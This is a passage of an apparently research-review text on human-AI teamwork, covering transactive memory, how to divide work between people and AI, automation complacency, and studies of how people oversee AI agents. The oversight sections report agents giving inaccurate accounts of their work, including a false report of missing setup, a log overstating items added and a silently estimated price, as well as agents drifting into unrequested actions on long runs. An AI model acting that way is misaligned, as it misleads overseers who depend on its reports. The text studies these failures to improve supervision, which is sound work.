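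Gupta, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Fostering Collective Intelligence in Human–AI Collaboration*, are more cautious than some who cite them. They set out a research programme called COHUMAIN, which treats people and AI agents as one system with collective memory, attention and reasoning. An AI in such a system might help people learn who knows what, or connect someone who needs a skill with someone who can teach it. But they explicitly do not claim that AI agents are people's "cultural peers". Designers set an agent's goals, which may include profit for a company outside the team. Gupta and colleagues allow that an AI may be part of the team's technology that people treat as a teammate.

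The alternative is to class the AI with books, notes and search engines. Wegner's theory already covers these, because a person's memory can include a record of where to look something up. Gupta and colleagues cite an experiment by Sparrow, Liu and Wegner (2011), in which people who expected to be able to find information online again remembered less of it but were better at remembering where it was. An external store is listed in people's directories but has no directory of its own, which fits the interviews quite well.

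An AI assistant differs from a store of information when something is missing. An empty folder is visibly empty, but a language model may produce a fluent answer about an amendment it never received. A good colleague would say that she had not seen the amendment, and might know who had. People list the assistant in their directories of who knows what and retrieve knowledge from it, which is enough for Hopf and colleagues to count it as part of the team's shared memory, but its own directory of the team is unreliable at best.

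A supervisor has to decide what she can leave to the assistant. If the analyst thinks of it as a member of the team, she may expect it to remind her about the amendment rule or to ask when a file is incomplete. Current evidence does not justify that expectation, so the rule also belongs in the department's checklist. This could change if suppliers build assistants that track who in a team knows what, and someone shows that they do so accurately.

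### What the surveys can show

Two surveys from 2026 applied transactive memory to generative AI on a larger scale. Akgun and Toker asked 891 college students, 645 in the United States and 246 in Türkiye, whether they had thought critically about the AI's output during an academic task, for example by assessing its reliability. Familiarity with AI was linked to this critical thinking only indirectly, through two habits: dividing and coordinating the work with the tool, and reworking its output instead of accepting it.

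The links with critical thinking are weak. Dividing and coordinating the work had the strongest single correlation, at 0.173, which corresponds to about 3% of the variation. The correlation for how credible students found the AI was close to zero, at 0.027. The outcome was measured with a single yes-or-no question, so a quick glance at one source could count the same as an hour of checking. Akgun and Toker also used the same data to choose which measures to include and to test the resulting model, which tends to make a model look better than it is. Each student described a partnership with a tool, so the results provide little evidence about teams.

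The other survey, *When AI Joins the Team!* (Annunziata, Choudhuri and colleagues, 2026), did ask its 152 software professionals about colleagues. Respondents who used AI with discernment, meaning that they knew which tasks to delegate and where their own expertise exceeded the tool's, consulted colleagues more. The paper had raised the possibility that they would consult less, but did not predict a direction. People one standard deviation higher on discerning use were about a quarter of a standard deviation higher on consultation (standardised coefficient about 0.25). Those who consulted more also reported less fragmented knowledge in their teams (−0.235). How well people coordinated their work with AI was not significantly related to how often they coordinated with each other.

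Respondents' comments suggest how this might work. Some looked things up with AI first and brought better questions to their colleagues. One senior developer said of the juniors, "we still review everything they do". Another respondent worried about juniors who relied on AI so much that they did not understand what they had built.

None of this shows that AI makes people talk to each other. Everyone in the survey already used AI, so there was no comparison group, and the scale measured how discerningly people used it, not how much. Someone who uses AI heavily and carelessly may well consult colleagues less. Frequent conversations with colleagues could also make people more discerning, by giving them more chances to hear where the AI fails. Respondents who like their team may also give favourable answers to everything. Answers to the consultation questions were not very consistent with each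 other: their Cronbach's alpha, a measure of consistency that researchers usually want above 0.70, was 0.40. Annunziata and colleagues describe discerning AI use as leading to consultation, and consultation to healthier teams, but the indirect effects that would establish this were not statistically significant.

Later papers can blur these distinctions. Meske and colleagues cite the intensive-care study as evidence that access to AI knowledge "leads to" more sharing between team members, but the study's design cannot show causation. Akgun and Toker call the ventilator a diagnostic agent, although it was used to ventilate the patient. To test for causation, researchers would have to give an assistant to randomly chosen teams for some months and withhold it from others. Before and after that period, each member could name the best person to ask about each of several subjects, and the researchers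 could compare these answers with tests of what everyone knew.

### What colleagues know about each other

There is a good theoretical reason to run such an experiment. When the analyst asks her legal colleague about an insurance clause, she gets an answer and also learns how far the colleague's knowledge extends. The colleague learns what the analyst is working on and what she finds difficult. Annunziata and colleagues argue that teams keep their directories of who knows what current through repeated exchanges like this. If the analyst asks the assistant instead, she may get an equally good answer, but neither her directory nor her colleague's changes. She might notice the loss only when the assistant fails and she no longer knows whom to ask.

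People may also come to know the same things. Meske and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Fügener and colleagues in which AI advice made people more accurate but reduced each person's unique knowledge. Small groups benefited, while the performance of larger ones could decline. A simple calculation shows why. If three analysts review the same drafts and each independently misses 20% of the errors, all three miss an error only 0.8% of the time (0.2³). If they all follow one assistant that misses 10%, each analyst misses half as many errors as before, but the group now also misses 10%, more than twelve times as many as before. Real colleagues are never fully independent and rarely follow an assistant on everything, so the actual loss would be smaller.

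Software that tells people who knows what may not solve the first problem. Gupta and colleagues report earlier work by two of them on a digital dashboard that tracked team members' knowledge and specialisms. The dashboard made both collective thinking and performance worse in teams small enough for people to have kept track without it.

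## How should knowledge and decisions be divided between people and AI?

A team can know what each member is good at and still give work to the wrong one. The analyst has to decide which questions to leave to her AI assistant, which to answer herself, and which of its answers to accept without seeing the evidence. People accept each other's answers this way every day, and philosophers have long argued about when it is reasonable.

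### Relying on knowledge you do not have

The philosopher Hardwig (1985) argued in *Epistemic Dependence* that a person can rationally believe a claim without having any evidence for it. For example, he believed that smoking causes lung cancer, and though he had no evidence of his own, he had good reason to think that other people did. In his account, a layman has good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons to believe the claim. The layman's main reason is that the expert has carried out the inquiry needed to settle the matter.

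Hardwig concluded that laymen should usually defer to experts. Nobody can study every subject, so someone who insisted on judging everything for himself would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs. Researchers depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig described a physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not know how the team arrived at a given number in it.

This kind of reliance is sound only if the chain ends with someone who has the evidence and B has good reason to think that A did the work. Hardwig also allows B to refuse to defer when A is biased, lying or covering up a mistake.

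An AI assistant sometimes meets these conditions. If it has processed the amendments, its statement of the governing law is based on the document that settles the question. If it has guessed from the main agreement, nobody in the chain has looked at that document, but the draft looks the same. The analyst can judge whether a lawyer has done the work by the lawyer's training, reputation and standing among other lawyers. To judge the assistant, she can use a log of the files it opened, if the product keeps one. She can also use its record on contracts she has checked, though an update can make that record out of date. The assistant has no career to protect, but its supplier has a commercial interest, and training on people's preferences may reward answers that please them.

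Hardwig defines an expert by sustained inquiry, so a model that is usually right without having investigated the case would hardly qualify. He also held that one person's reasons for trusting another are not evidence for what the other claims. Almassi rejects this in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, while agreeing that experts depend on each other. If a source's word can be evidence, then a line that has been right on 95 of 100 similar contracts gives the analyst evidence about this one, however the model produced it. This seems a better account of how people can reasonably rely on AI, but the strength of the evidence depends on how closely this contract resembles the earlier ones.

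Ahlstrom-Vij (2016), in *Is There a Problem with Cognitive Outsourcing?*, asks whether letting others collect and process information for us harms our ability to acquire true beliefs. By that standard, the analyst should rely on the assistant wherever it is more accurate than she is. Dellsén, in *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy*, defends the older ideal of evaluating evidence for oneself, at least for those who serve as experts. The analyst serves as one for her department, because her manager relies on her signature. If she signs only because the assistant is usually right, her manager will wrongly believe that she has evaluated the evidence herself.

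Both philosophers were discussing reliance on people, and their arguments can be reconciled here. The analyst can let the assistant answer wherever it is more accurate than she is, as long as she judges for herself where other people are counting on a second opinion.

### What a good division gains

Suppose a department has 100 contracts, of which 60 are routine and 40 unusual. The AI gets 95% of the routine ones right and 60% of the unusual ones. A person gets 80% of each kind right. The table shows how many answers would be right if either the AI or the person handled each contract.

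| Who answers | Routine (60) | Unusual (40) | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 57 | 24 | 81 |
| Person alone | 48 | 32 | 80 |
| Perfect division | 57 | 32 | 89 |
| Supervisor sorts 70% of cases correctly | 54.3 | 29.6 | 83.9 |
| Supervisor sorts at chance | 52.5 | 28 | 80.5 |

The AI and the person are almost equally accurate overall, but dividing the work perfectly would produce eight more right answers than the AI alone. The supervisor gets that benefit only if she can tell which contracts are unusual before anyone answers them. If she sorts a share *s* of each kind correctly, the total is:

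right answers = 72 + 17*s*

She would get 72 if she sent every contract to the wrong party, and 89 if she sent every one to the right party. To do better than the AI working alone, she has to sort more than 9/17 of the contracts correctly, or about 53%. If she sorts 70% correctly, she gets less than half of the possible gain over the AI.

The best division also changes as the AI improves. If an update raised its accuracy on unusual contracts to 85%, the AI alone would get 91 right. If the supervisor kept handling the unusual ones herself, the two together would still get only 89 right.

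### Letting the AI do the sorting

The AI could also decide which cases to pass to a person. Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2019) compared this with letting people decide which cases to pass to the AI, in *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration*, a working paper to which they later added experiments. They asked 449 people to classify 100 photographs, each with ten possible answers. One group worked alone, and another could hand any photograph to an image-recognition AI, knowing its average accuracy but not its answer.

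The researchers simulated the opposite arrangement afterwards, using the answers of a third group, who had classified every photograph. The AI's answer counted when its confidence score was at least 71.7%, the average accuracy of people working alone. Otherwise, the person's answer counted.

| Arrangement | Share right |
|---|---|
| People alone | 71.7% |
| AI alone | 77.0% |
| People delegate to the AI | 74.0% |
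| AI delegates to people | 87.0% |
| Best possible, if either was right | 89.9% |

People who could delegate to the AI did not do significantly better than people working alone, and they did worse than the AI. When the AI delegated to people, all but three of the 146 pairs did at least as well as the AI alone. The published version, *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration*, also concludes that working together improved on the AI's performance only when the AI delegated.

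A second experiment, with 453 people, tested why. Participants rated their certainty about each photograph from 1 to 4. Those who received no advice delegated 13% of the photographs and got 74.8% right. Those advised to delegate unless their certainty was 4 delegated 34% and got 76.7% right. When the software enforced this rule, accuracy was 77.5%, about what the AI achieved alone. People were therefore willing to use the AI, but delegating more photographs helped little because they often delegated the wrong ones.

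Fügener and colleagues blame poor metaknowledge, meaning that people did not know what they knew. On photographs that at least 70% of people classified correctly, average certainty rose with accuracy, but on harder ones the two had no clear relation. People did have some sense of their own limits. In the group without advice, the answers people kept were right 43% of the time at a certainty of 1 and 87% at a certainty of 4. The analysis of hard photographs also used averages for each photograph, so it could miss someone who was rightly certain about a breed of dog that most people got wrong.

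The AI was better calibrated, with an average confidence of 76.9%, almost exactly its accuracy. The arrangement also worked on blurred photographs, where the AI was right 54% of the time and people 48%. The combination reached about 63% with a suitable threshold, though that threshold was chosen afterwards.

A contract assistant may not be as good at this. If it misses amendments but is still confident in its reading, the analyst won't see the contracts it should have passed on. Fügener and colleagues acknowledge that people lose control when the AI delegates. The department could let the assistant sort contracts, but staff would still need to check a random sample of those the assistant kept.

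### Are people and AI better together?

An AI usually gives advice and a person makes the final decision. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 results from 106 experiments, nearly all of which used this arrangement. It distinguishes augmentation, where a person with AI does better than a person alone, from synergy, where the two together do better than either alone.

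The measure, Hedges' *g*, is the difference between two average scores divided by their pooled standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. If scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a *g* of 0.5 is a difference of 5 points. Combinations of people and AI scored higher than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but lower than the better of people alone and AI alone (*g* = -0.23). The table breaks down the second comparison.

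| Experiments | *g* for synergy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Choosing between set options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating content | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Person better than AI alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| AI better than person alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

Only 34 results involved creating content, and their average gain could be due to chance, although these results differed significantly from those for decision tasks. The analyst does both kinds of task. She creates a summary with the assistant, then decides whether to accept its governing-law line.

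The largest difference depended on who was better at the task to begin with. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate it with three tasks from one study by Cabrera and colleagues, including these two:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

They suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at recognising when to overrule the AI. That would explain both rows, but the meta-analysis does not test it directly. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference on average.

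The overall result does not show that people should be left out. Results varied enormously between experiments, so the average is a poor guide to any one job. Comparing the combination with whichever does better alone, the person or the AI, also assumes that a department already knows which that is. And a person may be there to take responsibility, or to notice something that the experiment did not score. Fixed divisions of labour have barely been tested. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of a task to people and AI in advance, and their small average gain was not statistically significant.

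The experiments are also old, published between January 2020 and June 2023. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that most of the systems were classifiers that predate today's leading language models. According to *Confirmation bias*, the loss disappeared when Vaccaro and colleagues looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023.

However, the loss reappears in *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated update of the meta-analysis from October 2026. Across 1,955 results, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). In the 171 results that also included the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.35, 95% confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18). This interval overlaps with the earlier one, so the loss has not clearly grown. Over 90% of the results could not have shown this loss because nobody measured the AI alone.

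People might work better with AI if they had a chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers in the original meta-analysis and found that only ten included conditions where participants learned the right answer after each case. The typical study had one session of about 30 cases and no practice. Average synergy was 0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without it, though neither figure was clearly different from zero.

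The contrast was stronger in experiments that showed the AI's explanations. Synergy was 0.30 with explanations and feedback, and −0.31 with explanations alone. Perhaps people need to learn which explanations accompany wrong answers before they can use them. But only 24 results came from experiments that combined explanations with feedback, and these experiments may have differed from the others in many ways. Berger and colleagues call for experiments that vary feedback directly.

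Fügener and colleagues ran one such experiment in 2021, with discouraging results. After every photograph, 141 people saw their own answer, the AI's answer and the right one, while another group saw none of this. Feedback changed neither accuracy (54.4% with it and 53.4% without) nor the share of photographs delegated, which stayed at about 12%. Accuracy was unusually low in both groups, so some participants may not have been trying. They also never saw the AI's confidence, and a hundred unrelated photographs may have few patterns to learn. An analyst who checks similar contracts every week has a better chance of learning what to delegate.

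*Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* reports that a separate meta-analysis of 52 studies, by Liu and colleagues, found better results when clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one handed the case to the other. Full synergy was again less common than expected. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026) reviewed 140 studies. Most reported benefits, but they usually measured short-term task performance rather than patient outcomes.

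### What a supervisor still has to know

Hardwig was pessimistic about laymen's ability to check experts. A patient who suspects his doctor is incompetent can ask questions and catch an obvious fraud, but he would generally need to know what doctors know to find out whether he is right. If all checking were like this, a supervisor would need to know as much as the AI, and there would be little point in having the AI.

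Checking an answer is often easier than producing it. To check the governing-law line, the analyst has to know that an amendment can override the main agreement, find the latest one and read the relevant clause. She can do this without remembering the contract or being able to summarise it in ten seconds. She also needs to recognise which contracts are unusual, or she will not know where to look.

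Checking a paragraph on damages caps requires knowledge of English law, because the analyst can't tell from the contract alone whether the assistant has misunderstood the law. Without legal training, she is in the same position as Hardwig's patient, and her review adds little beyond catching contradictions and misprints. She should pass that paragraph to her colleague in the legal team. A department could assign checks by asking, for each part of a summary, what evidence would expose a mistake and who can understand that evidence.

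*Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* (Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues, 2026) proposes a broader division. AI would retrieve and organise information, show where it came from, and flag inconsistencies. People would set the goals, interpret unusual cases and approve consequential decisions, because an AI cannot bear responsibility. The team would also agree in advance when to defer to the AI and when to override it. The paper draws this framework from earlier research and does not test it.

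An organisation can make someone responsible for a decision without ensuring that she knows enough to judge it. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns against keeping a person only "ceremonially 'in the loop'", and notes that people and AI may make the same mistakes because they rely on the same sources and assumptions. For example, an analyst who learned contract law mainly from an AI assistant would be poorly placed to catch its mistakes in that area.

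### Does relying on AI erode what people know?

A division of labour that works today may gradually reduce the knowledge it depends on. The best-known evidence on memory is Sparrow, Liu and Wegner's 2011 finding that people remember less of what they expect to be able to look up later. This is called the Google effect.

Attempts to replicate their paper have had mixed results. In 2018 Camerer and colleagues repeated 21 experiments from *Nature* and *Science*, and the one from this paper failed. Another attempt in 2020 was inconclusive. Both tested a related claim, that hard questions make people think of computers, originally measured by how slowly people named the colours of computer-related words. These results cast doubt on the paper but do not directly refute its findings on memory. Schooler and Storm later reproduced the memory effect, but only when participants had learned from experience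 that saved information would still be there. If they are right, people would forget more with a dependable assistant than with an unreliable one.

Forgetting can be useful. Storm and Stone found that saving one file helped people learn the material that came next, so the analyst may be right to stop memorising notice periods. Other findings are more worrying for supervision. In nine experiments published in 2015, Fisher and colleagues found that searching online led people to overestimate their own knowledge, which would make it harder to decide what to delegate. When Risko and colleagues secretly altered information that people had stored outside their own memory, people often failed to notice and came to remember the false version.

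Skills may fade too. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues reported on 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a statistically significant fall.

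The researchers interpret this as a possible loss of skill, but there was no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, and other things changed at the same time. The centres did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, including those with AI, so the doctors may have been more hurried or tired. Even with AI, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than before AI was introduced. Unless the AI made them worse while they were using it, this suggests that the patients or working conditions had changed. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built up over thousands of examinations. The doctors may instead have become less attentive when the AI was off.

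Clinicians have similar worries. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, an intensive-care doctor said that their examination skills were weaker than their predecessors' and that younger colleagues' skills had eroded further. This is one person's impression, and it seems to describe a decline that began before AI. Together with the colonoscopy study, it is a reason to measure skills over time, but it doesn't prove that AI erodes them.

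People can lose useful knowledge while becoming more accurate. Fügener and colleagues found in 2021 that AI advice reduced people's unique knowledge, which matters for dividing work. Suppose the person in the 100-contract example learns to answer as the AI does. Her accuracy rises from 80% to 95% on routine contracts and falls from 80% to 60% on unusual ones. She now gets 81 right by herself, one more than before, so an ordinary performance review would show a slight improvement. But a perfect division of the work would also get only 81 right, down from 89, because she no longer knows anything that the AI does not.

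The department could have her handle some contracts without seeing the assistant's draft. At the original rates, doing this for ten routine contracts would mean 1.5 fewer right answers on average. She could recover many of those by comparing her summary with the assistant's afterwards and opening the contract wherever they disagree. Unusual contracts would give her better practice for the work she is there to do, and she is more accurate than the assistant on them.

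## Do supervisors who lose track of the AI miss its errors?

However well a department divides its work, someone has to notice when the AI's share goes wrong. So far the analyst has checked the assistant's work one draft at a time. Suppose she now lets it work through a folder of forty contracts alone while she is at lunch. It opens the files, looks for amendments, records the governing laws in a register and emails suppliers about missing pages. When she comes back, the register is finished. She may still know where the assistant tends to fail, but she doesn't know which files it read this time or what it did when a file was missing.

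### The out-of-the-loop problem

Human-factors researchers describe people who leave a process to automation as "out of the loop". These people become slower to notice a fault and worse at taking over. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account, drawing on industrial plants and aircraft.

Someone who controls a plant by hand keeps a mental picture of its current state, made up more of earlier predictions and decisions than of raw readings. This picture takes time to build, and Bainbridge notes that operators of manual plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has only been watching lacks this picture, so if the automation fails suddenly, she has to act on very little information.

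Bainbridge also cites experiments in which even motivated people could not keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happened. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it, so that the readings look normal until the system can no longer compensate. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously", whereas a language model that fills a gap with a plausible guess hides its failure.

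Designers install automation because it decides better or faster than a person, then ask a person to check its decisions. That person cannot follow every decision as it happens, so she can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable. Bainbridge calls this an impossible task. It is possible for a single contract, because the analyst can take her time and open the amendment, but Bainbridge's description is closer to the truth for forty contracts.

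Bainbridge argued from existing research, and in 1995 Endsley and Esin Kiris tested part of that argument by automating a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from specialists. When the program failed, low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions. People's awareness also depended on how much control they had kept. The researchers thought people most likely lost awareness because they had stopped working through the information and were just receiving it.

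*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) summarises similar later research, which found that more automation improves routine performance and often reduces workload, but lowers situation awareness and makes recovery from a failure worse. A department that measures only routine output would miss both of these problems.

Being out of the loop differs from having a poor mental model, and aviation slides from SA Technologies, Endsley's company, list them as separate problems. One example in the slides is an Airbus A320 that crashed near Strasbourg in 1992, possibly because the crew entered a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute when they meant a descent angle of 3.3 degrees. Like the crew of Flight 401, the pilots may simply have lost track of what the automation was doing.

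### When an agent works alone

An AI agent plans a task and carries it out in many steps, using tools such as a browser or a file editor. Its supervisor often leaves while it works, unlike a plant operator, who sits at the controls while the process runs. The supervisor then has to work out what happened from the trace, a record of the agent's plan, actions and explanations.

An AI agent can fail to use information it has already found. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026) describes a recorded session in which a coding agent looked for a script in the wrong place after its own search had found the right one. Later it reported that the login setup for installing software packages was missing, although it had already inspected code that contained the setup. Someone who read only that report would have thought the setup didn't exist.

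Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, watched people supervise an agent called Magentic-UI, which operates a web browser. Twelve employees of a large technology company gave it three tasks at the same time. Leaving out attempts that ran out of time or hit technical faults, the person and agent together got the following results:

| Task | Wrong results |
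|---|---|
| Put a particular pizza in an online shopping cart | 1 of 9 |
| List all the tuna appetizers on a recipe site | 5 of 10 |
| Work out a family's saving from annual aquarium passes | 10 of 12 |

In the pizza task, the log listed three added items and the participant believed it, but the cart contained only two. In the aquarium task, the agent could not find the youth price in six attempts and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer.

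In a second study, 12 people, including eight from the first, judged whether the agent's finished answers were correct. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often said this was because the agent's process had looked reasonable. They correctly assessed wrong answers only 39% of the time when they had a flowchart of the agent's steps. A sensible sequence of steps is weak evidence that the answer is correct, because the agent may have made an error within one of the steps. In most of the failed recipe searches, for example, the agent went to a suitable page but did not scroll down to the recipes.

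The third study tested a new display on another group of 12. With it, they found errors faster but were not meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. The studies were small and the first two were exploratory, so the percentages are rough.

### Errors that pass the checks

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (*Looks Fine to Me*, 2026) designed an experiment around errors that show no outward sign. They first interviewed 12 regular AI users, who said they checked less when they were rushed, when little was at stake, or when the AI had been right several times in a row. Some realised only afterwards that they had been checking less. One remembered being "snapped" out of it when an AI cited an article that did not exist.

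The experiment had 36 participants aged 19 to 35, all with at least basic knowledge of Python. Each did six short tasks in two rounds of three. For each task, a coding agent wrote the required function directly into a file. Participants could then read and edit the code, try it on their own examples and question the agent. The code had to pass a set of automatic checks before they could submit it, and the instructions warned them that these checks covered only basic functionality.

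Each round contained three kinds of task, in an order that varied between participants:

- The agent's code was correct and passed the checks.
- The code had a silent defect, meaning that it was wrong but still passed.
- The code failed visibly, and a comment with the failed checks pointed out the problem.

In one task, the function had to add up each member's charges and subtract their refunds. Its silent defect was that it ignored the refunds. Anyone who entered a charge and an equal refund would have seen that the total was not zero, but rerunning the supplied example might not have revealed the defect.

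Participants readily spotted the visible failures, but they resolved silent defects in only 28 of the 71 tasks with a recorded outcome (39%). In 34 of the other 43 tasks (79%), they rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was almost as high when they had missed a defect as when they had resolved one (4.12 versus 4.30 in the first round, and 3.94 versus 4.22 in the second).

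They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks they resolved and 5.8 on those they did not. Some of the extra time came after they found the defect, when they had to repair the code and test it again, so five more minutes of checking might not have been enough to resolve the other tasks.

Dissanayake and colleagues also traced how far each review got. The table covers the 43 unresolved defects.

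| What the participant did | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the compulsory checks | 6 |
| Added general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

In most of these misses, the supervisor took some action. The largest group did extra checks that could not have exposed the problem, such as asking the agent to "check" its code without saying what to look for. The analyst would be doing much the same if she asked her assistant whether it was sure about the register.

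The share of defects that participants resolved varied with the task and their skill in Python. They resolved 75% of the refund defects, but only 8% of those in a task about merging overlapping class times. Beginners in Python resolved 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

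Participants also improved, from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, but their confidence barely changed. Between rounds, they saw how their first three solutions had done. In the second round, they were no more likely to add checks of their own, but they recognised defects more often. This fits the earlier evidence that people learn about an AI's errors when they find out the right answer, though the participants had also had more practice by then.

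### Does a visible failure make people more careful?

When a silent defect came directly after a visible failure, participants resolved it in 12 of 24 tasks (50%). When a correct task came between the two, they resolved the defect in 1 of 11 (9.1%). Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a failure briefly makes people look harder, and that one success may undo this effect. They call the evidence suggestive because only six people contributed the 11 tasks.

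The other results give more reason for caution. Overall, participants resolved 38.9% of the silent defects that came before a visible failure and 40% of those that came after. (The 40% corresponds to 14 successes, but the detailed counts show 13.) If the effect of a failure had only worn off, the rate should have returned to about 39%, but it fell to 9%. Chance could explain part of the drop, and so could harder tasks, though the difference remained significant after the researchers adjusted for each task's difficulty.

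The 38.9% figure isn't a clean baseline either, because every participant had already encountered a visible failure in the first round. To find out how long the effect lasts, researchers would need to vary the gap deliberately and test many more people.

The analyst still has reason to take the possibility seriously. If she finds one wrong governing law in the register, she will probably read the next entry closely. She may be less alert by the tenth, and she won't be able to tell from the register whether the assistant made the same mistake there.

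### Feeling careful, acting carefully and finding the error

Dissanayake and colleagues divide oversight into three parts:

1. Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully people think they evaluated the agent's work. The researchers measured it by ratings of confidence and thoroughness.
2. Behavioural oversight is what people visibly do to evaluate the work, such as reading the code, returning to the requirements or running a test.
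3. Effective oversight is whether they found and fixed the defect.

A supervisor may feel confident without having checked the AI's work, or may check it and still miss errors. The analyst might feel sure of the register, and the software might show that she opened all forty contracts, yet she could still have missed three wrong entries. An approval log would record only that she opened the contracts.

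Participants' confidence was a poor guide to effective oversight, but their ratings of their own thoroughness were somewhat better. These ratings averaged 4.14 out of 5 for resolved defects and 3.49 for missed ones. Sixteen participants resolved one silent defect and missed the other, and they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they resolved. However, participants who generally rated themselves higher did not check more than those who rated themselves lower. A supervisor may therefore find it useful to notice when she feels less thorough than usual, but a manager could not use these ratings to compare two analysts.

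Physical activity was also hard to interpret. Participants spent 62% of the time not typing on resolved tasks, compared with 43% on missed ones, perhaps because they were reading or thinking more. Neither eye movements nor heart activity reliably predicted who would find a defect.

The 39% figure is not a reliable estimate for ordinary work. The researchers planted the defects, the tasks were short, and the results depended heavily on which six tasks they chose. Four of every six tasks contained a defect, so participants had more reason for suspicion than most supervisors do. If Bainbridge is right about how people watch for rare faults, supervisors might do worse where errors are uncommon. But one participant said the tasks felt low-stakes and that they would check more if the work were important, so supervisors might do better when more is at stake.

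### How developers supervise coding agents

The experiment assigned people to review code. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 about how they supervise agents at work. Twelve participants worked at the same large technology company as the researchers, 12 used agents every day, and 13 had at least seven years of programming experience.

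Participants described four kinds of oversight, two of which take place before the agent starts work.

| Stage | What developers did | What made it difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up | Limited what the agent could do and wrote standing instructions for it | They knew little about how it worked and felt they had little control over it |
| Planning | Drafted a plan with the agent and split the task into small parts | They could not always tell how much detail it needed |
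| While the agent worked | Occasionally glanced at its log or reasoning | Its account could differ from what it did, and correcting it midway was unreliable |
| Afterwards | Read the changes and ran tests | They had not written the code, there was a lot of it, and after each fix they had to review it again |

The participants in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study rarely watched an agent while it worked. The researchers think this is because participants gave it small tasks that it finished quickly. A few participants relied on indirect signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run. One had noticed that after 30 minutes to an hour an agent might start doing things nobody had asked for. When another saw an agent go wrong, they stopped it, rewrote the request and started again, because redirecting it didn't work.

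The developers discussed reviewing more than any other kind of oversight, and their practices varied. One read and approved every line because his coworkers would rely on him to know what the code did. Others used shortcuts, which Dhanorkar and colleagues sort into four types.

Some supervisors assumed the agent had followed its plan and judged the result largely by whether the plan looked good. One said, "I don't care what it does in between." But an agent can depart from its plan, and a plan written in advance cannot show how the agent handled something unexpected. In the aquarium task, a plan to look up each ticket price would have been sensible. The error occurred when the agent could not find one of the prices and estimated it.

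Others took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. The silent-defect experiment shows how that can fail, and several developers recognised that this check is only as reliable as the tests. One argued that people could stop reading the code altogether if they took full responsibility for the test cases.

A third shortcut was to skim the output, the agent's reasons or its summary of changes for anything odd. Skimming can catch a missing file or a pointless function, but it is less likely to catch a wrong entry that looks like all the others.

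Finally, developers tended to trust the agent on subjects they did not know. One released a feature in a programming language he had not known a month earlier. He reviewed every line and thought they "looked legit", but admitted he couldn't judge code in that language. Another gave the same request to two agents and felt more confident when their answers agreed. Agreement is some evidence that an answer is right, but not much if both agents tend to make the same mistakes.

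Dhanorkar and colleagues argue that supervisors need these shortcuts because nobody has time to follow everything an agent does. That is reasonable, and a shortcut that misses few serious errors may be well worth using. But the interviews cannot show how many errors each shortcut misses. They are also over a year old and cover experienced users at well-resourced companies. Developers who now give agents longer tasks may supervise them differently.

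### Is a wrong picture of the AI to blame?

A supervisor can miss an AI's error even when she is right about what the AI knows. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats monitoring as a signal detection task, in which a person looks for cues that something is wrong. She may miss a cue because the interface hides it or shows it too briefly, or because she lacks attention, motivation or training.

Participants could have left the refund defect in place for several reasons. One might have assumed that the agent knew how to handle refunds, which would be a wrong entry in the directory. Another might have doubted it but not thought of a test, and a third might have wanted to finish. Dissanayake and colleagues did not ask participants what they believed the agent knew, so the results do not show which of these explanations apply. In four tasks, someone recognised the defect but failed to fix it, so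 the immediate problem was the repair.

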